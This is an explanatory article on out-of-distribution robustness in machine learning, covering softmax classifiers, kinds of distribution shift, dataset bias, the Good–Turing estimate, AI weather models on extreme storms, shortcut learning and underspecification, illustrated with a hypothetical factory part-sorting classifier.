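# Out-of-distribution robustness in deployed machine learning: why training data is incomplete, how classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what a confidence score should do

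## What a trained classifier assumes about the inputs it will meet

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and the software that reads traffic signs in a car. The builders collect examples, label each with the correct class, and use an optimisation procedure to search for a rule that reproduces those labels, rather than writing the rule themselves. The examples are finite, so the finished program will receive inputs that nobody collected. Many of these closely resemble the examples. Others come from a different source or are of a different kind, and researchers call them out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. OOD robustness means staying accurate on such inputs or, where that is impossible, signalling that the answer is unreliable.

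In a hypothetical factory, a camera above a conveyor belt photographs 50,000 metal parts a day, and a classifier sorts them into good, scratched or dented. Engineers trained it on 100,000 photographs that inspectors had labelled by hand. So far it has run as a prototype, with an inspector beside it. The company now wants to run it at full volume, with little supervision and a stated reliability. Whether that is wise depends on how closely future parts resemble those in the training photographs.

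### From photographs to probabilities

To the computer a photograph is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. From this list, written x, the classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. In the simplest design the logit for class j is a weighted sum, oⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ holds one weight for every number in the list and bⱼ is a constant. A deep neural network puts the pixels through many layers of intermediate calculation first and takes the weighted sum at the end. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. With three classes it reads:

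pⱼ = exp(oⱼ) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + exp(o₃))

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through an example with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. We can assign these to the classes good, scratched and dented. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by the total gives 21%, 69% and 10%, so the classifier's answer is "scratched". Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the percentages, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

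Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights. For each training photograph, the procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the part in the example really is scratched, the loss is 0.37; if it is dented, the loss is 2.30, about six times as much. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. For a part that really is scratched, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A small step downhill therefore raises the "scratched" logit and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the probability it wrongly received. The procedure repeats such steps over the whole collection, usually many times. The total loss includes only the 100,000 photographs in that collection, so the classifier's output on a photograph unlike any of them comes from weights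 that were chosen without regard to it.

### What a test score measures

A classifier could get every training photograph right by memorising it, so engineers count its mistakes on a separate test set that plays no part in the fitting. This test error estimates the population error, the share of mistakes over everything the classifier might meet, as a poll estimates a vote. If the population error is e and the test set has n examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(e(1−e)/n), which is never more than √(0.25/n). From this, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* derives a rule of thumb that 10,000 test examples suffice to place the error within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A stricter bound, which does not rely on large-sample approximations, requires about 15,000.

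Suppose the factory's engineers test the classifier on 10,000 more photographs and find that 99% of its answers are correct. At an error rate near 1%, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points either way. The company can then expect about 400 to 600 wrongly sorted parts a day, which is a precise and useful estimate if it is correct.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that must hold for a test score to estimate the population error: the test data must be independent of the model, the samples must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. "Distribution" here means the full range of possible inputs, with their true classes and how often each occurs. It can be pictured as an enormous urn of labelled photographs from which someone draws blindly, putting each photograph back. These conditions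 support a conclusion only about the urn that supplied the test set. To draw a conclusion about next month's parts, the company must also assume that next month's photographs come from the same urn. Together, these assumptions are usually called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses the name "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, test and live data all share one distribution.

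The test score cannot support that premise, because the test set normally comes from the same collection as the training set and lacks whatever the collection lacks. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a real start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men's blood was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. The chapter explains that a classifier would separate the students from the patients almost perfectly, because the two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. A test set held back from those samples would have produced the same near-perfect score.

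Once the premise fails, the test score provides no information about accuracy on the new inputs without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. The same chapter gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay exactly the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier that was 99% right is now 99% wrong, and no inspection of the pictures could reveal the change. Real changes are seldom this extreme, and partial knowledge of a change can put limits on the accuracy. If 95% of the factory's parts still come from the old urn, the test score still applies to those parts, but not to the other 5%, or 2,500 parts a day. Overall accuracy therefore lies between about 94%, if the classifier gets every unfamiliar part wrong, and 99%, if it gets every one right.

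### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If y is the true class of an input x, then p(x, y) is how often the two occur together. It equals the frequency of the input, p(x), times the chance of the class given that input, p(y|x). It also equals the frequency of the class, p(y), times the frequency of the input within that class, p(x|y). In the textbook kinds of shift, one factor in a pair changes while the other stays the same.

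In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, as the factory's lamp ages, the photographs get darker, but the same parts are still scratched. A classifier that had learned p(y|x) correctly for every possible photograph would still give correct probabilities. But training fitted the classifier only to brighter photographs, so it may be wrong on the dark ones.

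*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the class frequencies, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. Suppose that 98% of the training parts were good and 1% were dented, and that a worn press then changes these shares to 94% and 5%. Dented parts look the same as before, but the right answer for a doubtful photograph can change. Suppose the classifier gives one photograph a 70% probability of being good and 30% of being dented, and that its probabilities were calibrated under the old conditions, meaning that they matched real frequencies. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of its class's new share to its old one (94/98 for good and 5 for dented), then rescaling so that they sum to one, gives 31% good and 69% dented.

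Concept shift changes what the labels mean. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines it as a change in the relation p(y|x). For example, a customer of the factory might tighten the specification, so that a faint mark inspectors used to pass as good now counts as a scratch. The photographs would look the same as before, so only new labels or a notice from the sales department would reveal the shift.

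A new-class input belongs to a category that is missing from the classifier's list. The technical literature often calls this "semantic shift", which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the appearance of classes not seen in training. If a classifier that labels parts as good, scratched or dented receives a cracked part, its softmax still divides 100% among those three labels, so every available answer is wrong. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses the term "closed-set assumption" for the underlying premise that no classes exist beyond those in the training data.

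Sources use these terms inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for label shift but illustrate it with a new class arriving, while Valdenegro-Toro classifies new classes as covariate shift. The distinction between label shift and a new class matters in practice, because reweighting the probabilities can correct for a change in the frequency of known classes but not for a class the model has no probability for. Different kinds of shift can also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and analyses the two in combination. Parts from a new steel supplier could easily be shinier and also dent more often, giving the factory both shifts at once.

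### Staying accurate and raising a flag

Robustness, as defined at the start, consists of OOD generalisation and OOD detection, which Valdenegro-Toro insists are different problems with very different methods. OOD generalisation aims for a classifier that stays accurate when the data change. OOD detection leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and adds a second decision, which is to flag the input if s(x), a score for how unfamiliar it is, reaches a threshold λ.

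Whether a correct answer or a flag is wanted depends on the shift. Under the ageing lamp, every part still has a correct answer, and the factory wants it. A detector that flagged every dark photograph would be right each time, but it would send 50,000 parts a day to the inspectors. For the cracked part, no answer on the list is correct, so a flag is the best available outcome. Neither response fits the worn press or the tightened specification well. In both cases, each photograph on its own looks just like the training photographs, so a detector that examines one input at a time cannot detect the shift. The worn press would at least show up in the daily totals, whereas the new specification would not change the photographs at all.

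### The world, the operating conditions and the learned part

Engineers who build safety-critical systems instead write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the heaviest rain or the highest wind speed, and call this description the operational design domain. Their safety claims hold only inside it. Hodge and colleagues combine this idea with the statistical one in a picture of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter. It contains C, the operational design domain, which in turn contains M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers. M has holes, labelled B, where the model goes wrong even though the data covered them.

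Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C because nobody designed the car to meet one. A rare European sign lies inside C because the car is supposed to handle it, but it may lie outside M because it appears in too few training images. A third sign belongs in B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the model happened not to learn that sign with them.

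The same sorting applies on a factory floor. Suppose the written domain covers one type of part, with lamp brightness within 20% of nominal. A part from another product line that lands there by mistake falls outside C. If the engineers took all 100,000 training photographs in the first week of a new lamp's life, a part under a lamp 15% dimmer falls inside C but outside M. A hairline scratch near the rim falls in B if it appears in hundreds of training photographs but the model never learned to tell it reliably from a reflection. The classifier should refuse to classify the stray part, while the dim lamp requires more photographs and the scratch requires a better model. A test set from the same first week could reveal the problem with scratches if it included enough of them, but it would contain no dim photographs.

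"Out of distribution" (OOD) is therefore a relative term. Hodge and colleagues count the uncovered part of C, and the holes in M, as OOD with respect to the model although they are inside the operational design domain. An operator can comply with every written condition and still feed the classifier inputs that it has no basis for classifying. The picture simplifies M by giving it a clear edge. People can read C because it is a document, but nobody can draw the edge of M, which runs through a space with as many dimensions as the photograph has numbers. The picture also leaves out how often each kind of input occurs. The worn press moves no part across any boundary, but it changes how many parts fall in each place, which is enough to make the 99% figure out of date.

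## Why training data leaves part of reality out

A trained model covers less than its full operational design domain for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The first arises when people choose where to collect data. The factory's engineers photographed only what came down one belt while the camera was recording. A researcher who types "car" into an image search engine gets pictures of the cars that people like to photograph.

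### How the examples are selected

Nobody can directly measure what an image collection omits, because that would require comparing it with a complete record of the visual world, and any such record would be another collection with its own omissions. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) acknowledged this and used an indirect test called "Name That Dataset". If two collections were both fair samples of the same world, it should be hard to tell which of them a picture came from. They trained a simple classifier to identify the source of 1,000 images from each of 12 collections then popular in object recognition, and tested it on 300 new images from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

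Some of the classifier's success at naming the source was to be expected, since a few of the collections were meant to show street scenes and others single objects. To reduce this effect, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the collections. The classifier still named the source for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by guessing. One collection tended towards side views and another towards racing cars. Such differences also made classifiers perform worse on other collections. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested every classifier on all six. The average score (average precision, which rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without) was 53.4% on the collection a classifier was trained on and 27.5% on the others.

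Those collections were small by later standards, and researchers spent the following decade building larger and more varied ones. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of these: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion images from a general crawl of the web. They trained a network on a million images from each collection to predict which one a picture came from. It was correct for 84.7% of held-out pictures, where guessing gives 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. With six collections, a network was still correct 69.2% of the time.

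As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of pictures at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise the training pictures when there were few enough of them, but its accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 33%, which is what guessing would achieve. This rules out the possibility that a large network will find a difference between any two sets of pictures.

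Researchers disagree about what the network picks up on. Liu and He thought it was partly content, because the network remained accurate when they blurred the images, added noise or altered the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to image size. The collections differ in the typical size of their images, and shrinking every image to one standard size leaves traces that depend on the original size. They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square, which is a common size in DataComp. The networks labelled between 75% and 83% of them "DataComp". To isolate content, they described each picture with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and had an algorithm sort the descriptions into three groups without using the sources. The best matching of groups to collections was right for 47% of pictures. Where the groups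 did match, they had coherent themes: people, interiors and clothing in CC, product shots in DataComp, and outdoor views in YFCC.

That 47% is probably closer to a lower bound than a fair estimate, since this kind of grouping finds only the most prominent divisions. A linear classifier trained on the same descriptions reached 67%, though it could also exploit the resizing traces. Either way, the collections come from different distributions, and a model trained on one of them may come to depend on the themes or the traces. The resulting loss in performance has to be measured for each task, as Torralba and Efros did with cars.

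### A fixed list of labels

Developers also choose the list of classes before a system is deployed, so it may later receive inputs that belong to none of them. This happened in a 2019 skin-lesion challenge run by ISIC, an international archive of skin images. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the 25,331 training images covered eight diagnoses, while 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belonged to an "unknown" category that appeared only in the test. A classifier limited to those eight diagnoses therefore cannot exceed about 75% accuracy on the test.

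If developers remove the unknown images from an evaluation, the score no longer reflects the problem. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a system built for the eight diagnoses and evaluates it on the 6,191 images left after excluding the unknown ones. This is a reasonable way to compare systems on the eight diagnoses, but the score only measures how well a system would do if every patient had one of them.

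Adding a class called "other" is an incomplete repair, because the system learns what belongs in that class only from the examples someone supplies. Torralba and Efros tested this too. They took detectors that had learned to distinguish "car" or "person" from the background pictures in one collection, and tested them on background pictures from all six collections. For three of the collections, performance fell by about 20%. Similarly, a factory system whose "other" class contained only stray bolts and cracked parts could fail to classify a glove on the belt as "other".

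### Rare kinds and the Good–Turing estimate

Even a careful collector with a long list of labels will miss rare cases. More than half of the ISIC training images show ordinary moles, while two of the rarer diagnoses have fewer than 300 images each, and even rarer conditions have none. A sample can still be used to estimate how common the missing kinds are, combined. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

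Suppose that inputs fall into kinds, much finer than the class labels: a scratch that crosses the rim, say, or an oil drop shaped like a dent. Kind i turns up with probability pᵢ, and the sample consists of n independent draws. The chance that all n draws miss kind i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The next input is of an unseen kind with expected probability

Uₙ = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Now count the kinds that appear exactly once, and call their number N₁. For kind i this happens with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n draws can be the hit and the other n − 1 must miss. Adding over all kinds and dividing by n gives

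E[N₁]/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = Uₙ₋₁

In a large collection of n photographs, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is about N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. To see why, suppose we remove one photograph at random. The remaining n − 1 contain no other of its kind exactly when it is one of the N₁ photographs whose kind appears once, which has probability N₁/n. The expected value of N₁/n is therefore exactly the expected chance of drawing an unseen kind after n − 1 draws, and one more draw hardly changes that chance in a large sample.

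If 300 kinds occur once among the factory's 100,000 photographs, the estimate is 0.3%, or about 150 unfamiliar parts in a day's 50,000. Its random error is modest, with a standard deviation of roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 100, that is about 11 parts a day. The estimate gives only the expected number of unfamiliar parts, and some of them will be easy to classify, since an odd scratch may still look like a scratch. The estimate is also consistent with the 99% test score. A test set of 10,000 photographs from the same distribution should contain about 30 photographs of unseen kinds, so the score already includes mistakes on them. However, the score gives a missed hairline fracture the same weight as a missed smudge.

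The estimate depends on several assumptions. Someone must sort the photographs into kinds, because the labels good, scratched and dented do not record them, and an inspector who draws finer distinctions will find more kinds that occur once. The draws must also be independent. If a burr on the press marks 40 parts in a row, one accident is counted as a kind that occurs 40 times, and N₁ is too low. Most importantly, the next part must come from the same distribution as the photographed parts. A kind that could not occur during collection has pᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to either sum. If a new supplier provides 2% of the steel from next month and parts made from it look different, the belt will carry another 1,000 unfamiliar parts a day, but the estimate will stay at 150.

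### Instruments and settings that differ

A part can become unfamiliar to a classifier without changing, as it did under the ageing lamp. Valdenegro-Toro points out that sensors only approximate the world, and that a phone camera in dim light gets some pixels wrong. Hodge and colleagues list less obvious faults, such as a camera mounting that works loose and vibrates, or a software module that reports degrees Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit. The system would then treat a 20 °C room as 20 °F, or about −7 °C.

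Saleknia and Sabokrou tested the effect of processing alone. They ran DataComp images through a program that sharpens and enlarges pictures, which gave each image a processed copy with the same content. People would call the original and the copy the same picture, but a network trained to tell them apart was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In medicine, data from a different site usually also comes from a different instrument. Wachinger and colleagues, cited by Saleknia and Sabokrou, trained a classifier to identify which dataset a brain scan came from, and it was right for 71.5% of scans. Adjusting the scans to reduce differences between imaging sites lowered that figure, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on differences in scanners and their settings, though the patients may have differed too. A diagnostic model can rely on the same differences, which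 is one reason such models fail at new hospitals.

### A world that changes

In a 2024 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Sara Beery argued that no dataset has ever represented all of reality. Even billions of images do not change this, because data gathered today may not represent next month. For example, a model trained on street scenes from Cambridge may encounter snow, the maker of the cameras on Google's Street View cars may issue an update, or a rare category may become common or disappear. She also warned that the usual way of testing hides the problem. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets puts examples recorded close together in time and place in both sets, which makes the score too high.

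A rare event can be hard to distinguish from a change in the world. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The AI weather models they examined were trained on data for 1979 to 2020 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The heaviest 12-hour rainfall around Dubai in that data was 33 mm, while the 2024 storm brought 60 mm. Sun and colleagues estimate that a day of rain like that occurs about once in 150 years. At that rate, a 42-year record has roughly a 75% chance of containing no such day even if the climate never changes, since (149/150)⁴² is about 0.75.

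Rarity alone could explain the gap, so the storm by itself does not show whether the climate had shifted. Similarly, a classifier's operator cannot determine from one strange input whether the distribution of inputs has changed, and may need many more to find out.

### Systems that change what they predict

People, unlike the weather, can change their behavior in response to a prediction. Beery mentions that some of the first research on deliberately misleading inputs, from 2004, examined whether senders could write messages designed to get past spam filters. A filter's first training messages come from senders who have never faced that filter. Once it is running, senders rewrite their messages to get past it. No collection made beforehand, however large, could have included the rewritten messages, because they were written in response to the filter.

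A deployed model can change the data it is later trained on, an effect that Juan Perdomo and colleagues named "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper. In their setup, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the deployed model. Retraining changes θ, which changes the data again.

Suppose the factory also forecasts next week's share of dented parts, and the maintenance crew services the press more thoroughly when the forecast is bad. Without the extra maintenance, 4% of parts would be dented, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough work to lower that share by half a point. A forecast of 4% then leads to 2%, so it looks wrong because people acted on it. The engineers retrain on the new figure and forecast 2%, the crew does less maintenance, and 3% of parts come out dented. Further rounds give 2.5% and 2.75%, approaching 2.67%, where the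 forecast matches the outcome. If each forecast point instead removed a point and a half, the process would never settle, and the share would alternate between 4% and zero. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

A deployed classifier can also affect which of its mistakes people record. If a factory scraps every part that its classifier labels as dented, no inspector sees the good parts among them. The next training set will contain corrections for damaged parts the classifier missed, but none for good parts the factory threw away.

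### Whether more data closes the gap

Collecting more data can largely close the gap for rare kinds of input, as long as the kinds and their frequencies don't change. A kind of damage that affects one part in a million has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 photographs, a 37% chance with a million, and less than a 1% chance with five million, which is the number of parts the factory's belt carries in 100 days. But damage ten times as rare takes ten times as many photographs, and one photograph is seldom enough to learn from.

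A larger sample from the same source cannot add what the source lacks, and it reproduces the source's bias more precisely. Liu and He's network got better at telling image collections apart as its training set grew. It identified the right collection for 72.4% of images after training on 10,000 from each, 80.1% after 100,000, and 84.7% after a million.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, separated the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its content. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that takes the state of the global atmosphere, described by 20 variables, and computes the state six hours later. FourCastNet forecasts rather than classifies, but like a classifier it is fitted to a finite record. They trained versions of it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. One version had the full record.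 For another, they deleted every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Because low pressure marks a strong cyclone, this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step scale of cyclone strength. A third version also lost a quarter of the data, but at random and with all the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which in ERA5 means pressure below 970 hPa.

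The version with a random quarter of the record deleted forecast these storms about as well as the full version. Both did fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version without strong cyclones, which was also missing a quarter of the record, failed. Its storms stopped deepening near the lowest pressures in its training data and barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already past the threshold, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Nothing in the output marked these forecasts as unreliable. The usual summary scores didn't reveal the problem either, since all three versions were about equally good on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

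Some knowledge did transfer between oceans. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of the model, one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Each could still forecast that Category 5 storms in the affected ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the full model on 3 of 13 storms there. Winter storms outside the tropics did not help, although the training data contained many with pressures just as low. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while winter storms draw on the contrast between warm and cold air, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Training on storms that work the same way seems to have mattered more than training on storms from the same ocean.

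The Dubai storm fits that pattern. Two of the three models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead, far above the previous local record of 33 mm; the third, FuXi, stayed below that record. Sun and colleagues found that the training data contained many storms of the same type, at least as wet, from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They attribute the successful forecasts to those storms and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain. Their evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment, because they did not train new models without the similar storms. By analogy, the factory's classifier may have no trouble with a scratch that is new to one product if the same scratch is common on another product in the training set.

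Newer models than FourCastNet do better on extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models which produce a range of possible forecasts clearly beat the leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region they examined. A learned model can therefore forecast record-breaking events well, although the comparison doesn't show whether this depended on similar heat elsewhere in the training data. Results for cyclones are mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) report that the best AI model predicted storm positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025, but still made peak winds too weak. This may be partly because ERA5 itself understates the maximum winds of cyclones, a bias that another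 40 years of ERA5 data would repeat.

Adding data from a different source can help when adding more of the same data does not. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models, even though it represents the atmosphere at a much coarser resolution. Broad pretraining also relies on the benefit of varied data, which Liu and He observed with photographs. They trained networks without labels on each of six collections, and another on a mixture of all six with the same total number of images. The mixture gave the lowest average loss across the six collections, 1.87 against 1.91 for the best single collection, but on each collection it did worse than the network trained on that collection alone.

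## How a classifier reaches a confident wrong answer on an unfamiliar input

Suppose a cracked part passes under the factory's camera. The classifier has no label for cracks, and none of its 100,000 training photographs shows one, but it does the same calculation as for any other part. The network's layers turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the network computes the logits as weighted sums of those features.

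A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, but two are enough to show what can happen. Let ℓ measure how strongly thin dark lines stand out in the photograph and s how much smooth shading there is, and suppose training has produced these logits:

good: 3 − 2ℓ − 2s
scratched: 3ℓ
dented: 3s

A typical scratched part might have ℓ = 2 and s = 0.2. Its logits are −1.4, 6 and 0.6, which give "scratched" a probability of 99.5%. A crack is also a thin dark line, often darker than a scratch. If the cracked part has ℓ = 3 and the same shading, its logits are −3.4, 9 and 0.6, and the probability of "scratched" rises to 99.98%. The classifier is more confident about the crack, which it mislabels, than about the scratch.

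### Features that separate only the known classes

Training keeps features that lower the loss, which are those that help separate good, scratched and dented parts. The depth of a mark would separate cracks from scratches, but if the training data contains no cracks, computing depth may not lower the loss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to share a feature separating the two animals.

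A classifier can also learn the wrong feature for the classes it was trained on, because using any cue that predicts the label in the training data lowers the loss. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They built an example with 4,000 images, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the other two. A classifier could solve this task by judging shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), or checking position, and testing it on images with the same arrangement would not reveal which rule it had learned.

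Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain network, in which each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, and it classified all the training images correctly. When they placed the shapes at random positions in 2,000 new images, its accuracy dropped to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position. A convolutional network trained on the same images stayed at 100%. It applied the same small filters across the whole image and averaged the results over all positions, so it had little information about where a shape was. The rule a network learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

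The problem in that toy example from 2020 persists in models intended for medicine. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined models that infer a tumour's genetic features from microscope images. One task was to detect mutations in the gene BRAF. In bowel cancer, these mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. The models had learned a mixture of the two signals instead of isolating the one for BRAF.

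An invented example shows how a good overall score can hide this. Suppose 40 of 200 tumours have MSI, and BRAF is mutated in 30 of those 40 and in 10 of the other 160. A model that detects only MSI, and predicts a BRAF mutation whenever MSI is present, is right for 30 + 150 = 180 tumours, or 90%. But it predicts a mutation in all 40 tumours with MSI, so it cannot separate the 30 that have one from the 10 that don't. The real models were less crude than this, but the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested them only on tumours with MSI, or only on high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

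A misleading correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends testing for it by changing the suspected cue while keeping the medical content of the image the same. The result can still depend on how researchers change the cue. For example, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that image networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Their evidence was composite pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, which networks tended to classify by the skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these composites also spread the texture across the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does.

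Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from pictures. When they smoothed away fine texture, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shape of small parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network trained with a more modern method kept 62% on the shuffled pictures. With its original training, the network therefore depended heavily on one kind of cue, which seems better described as local shape than as texture, and better training reduced that dependence.

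### Equal test scores, different networks

Two networks trained in the same way on the same photographs often make different mistakes, which suggests that shortcuts don't come only from the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. Some of these models may work on data from outside that distribution and others may not, and their test scores don't show which.

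"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a standard model of an epidemic as an illustration. The model's two unknowns are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair and less than 5% under the second. More numerous or more precise early case counts could not settle which pair is right, and a fitting procedure would return one or the other depending on where its search began.

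A deep network has millions of unknowns, so many more such ties are possible. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test pictures, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Picking the network with the best ordinary accuracy would not have helped much, because ordinary accuracy was not clearly correlated with accuracy on the altered pictures.

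A larger network, first trained on some 300 million other images, was much more accurate on the pixelated pictures, at 55.5%, and its accuracy varied less between runs. But on pictures with reduced contrast, its accuracy varied more than ResNet-50's, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8.

The random seed can affect confidence as well as accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. For the four types of camera in the training data, the stated probabilities of two copies matched the real frequency of disease almost equally well. For a fifth type, which the training data lacked, one copy's probabilities matched much better than the other's. The fifth type supplied only 287 test images, so the size of the difference is uncertain,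 but a hospital with that camera could have received either copy, and the usual test on familiar cameras would not have revealed the difference.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026) reports the same pattern in a current speech-to-text model. It compares six versions of the model, each adapted from the same starting weights on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, but with a different random seed. The seed could affect little besides the order of the recordings and which units training switched off at random. On new audiobook recordings, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. Transcription is not classification, but the difficulty is the same.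 Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most of the measures studied, but did not remove it.

If the factory's engineers trained their classifier ten times, they might get ten networks that all score 99%. One might classify a crack as a scratch, mainly because it is dark, while another might classify it as a dent because it distorts the surface around it. The training photographs contain no cracks, so training penalized neither mistake.

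### A softmax with no "none of these"

The softmax divides 100% among the listed classes, so its probabilities are conditional on the part being good, scratched or dented. They do not include the chance that the part is none of these.

An input unlike any known class could produce low logits for every class, but the softmax discards that information because it uses only the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 7 and 6 give the first class a probability of 84%, and so do logits of −6, −8 and −9, although the second set indicates little support for any class.

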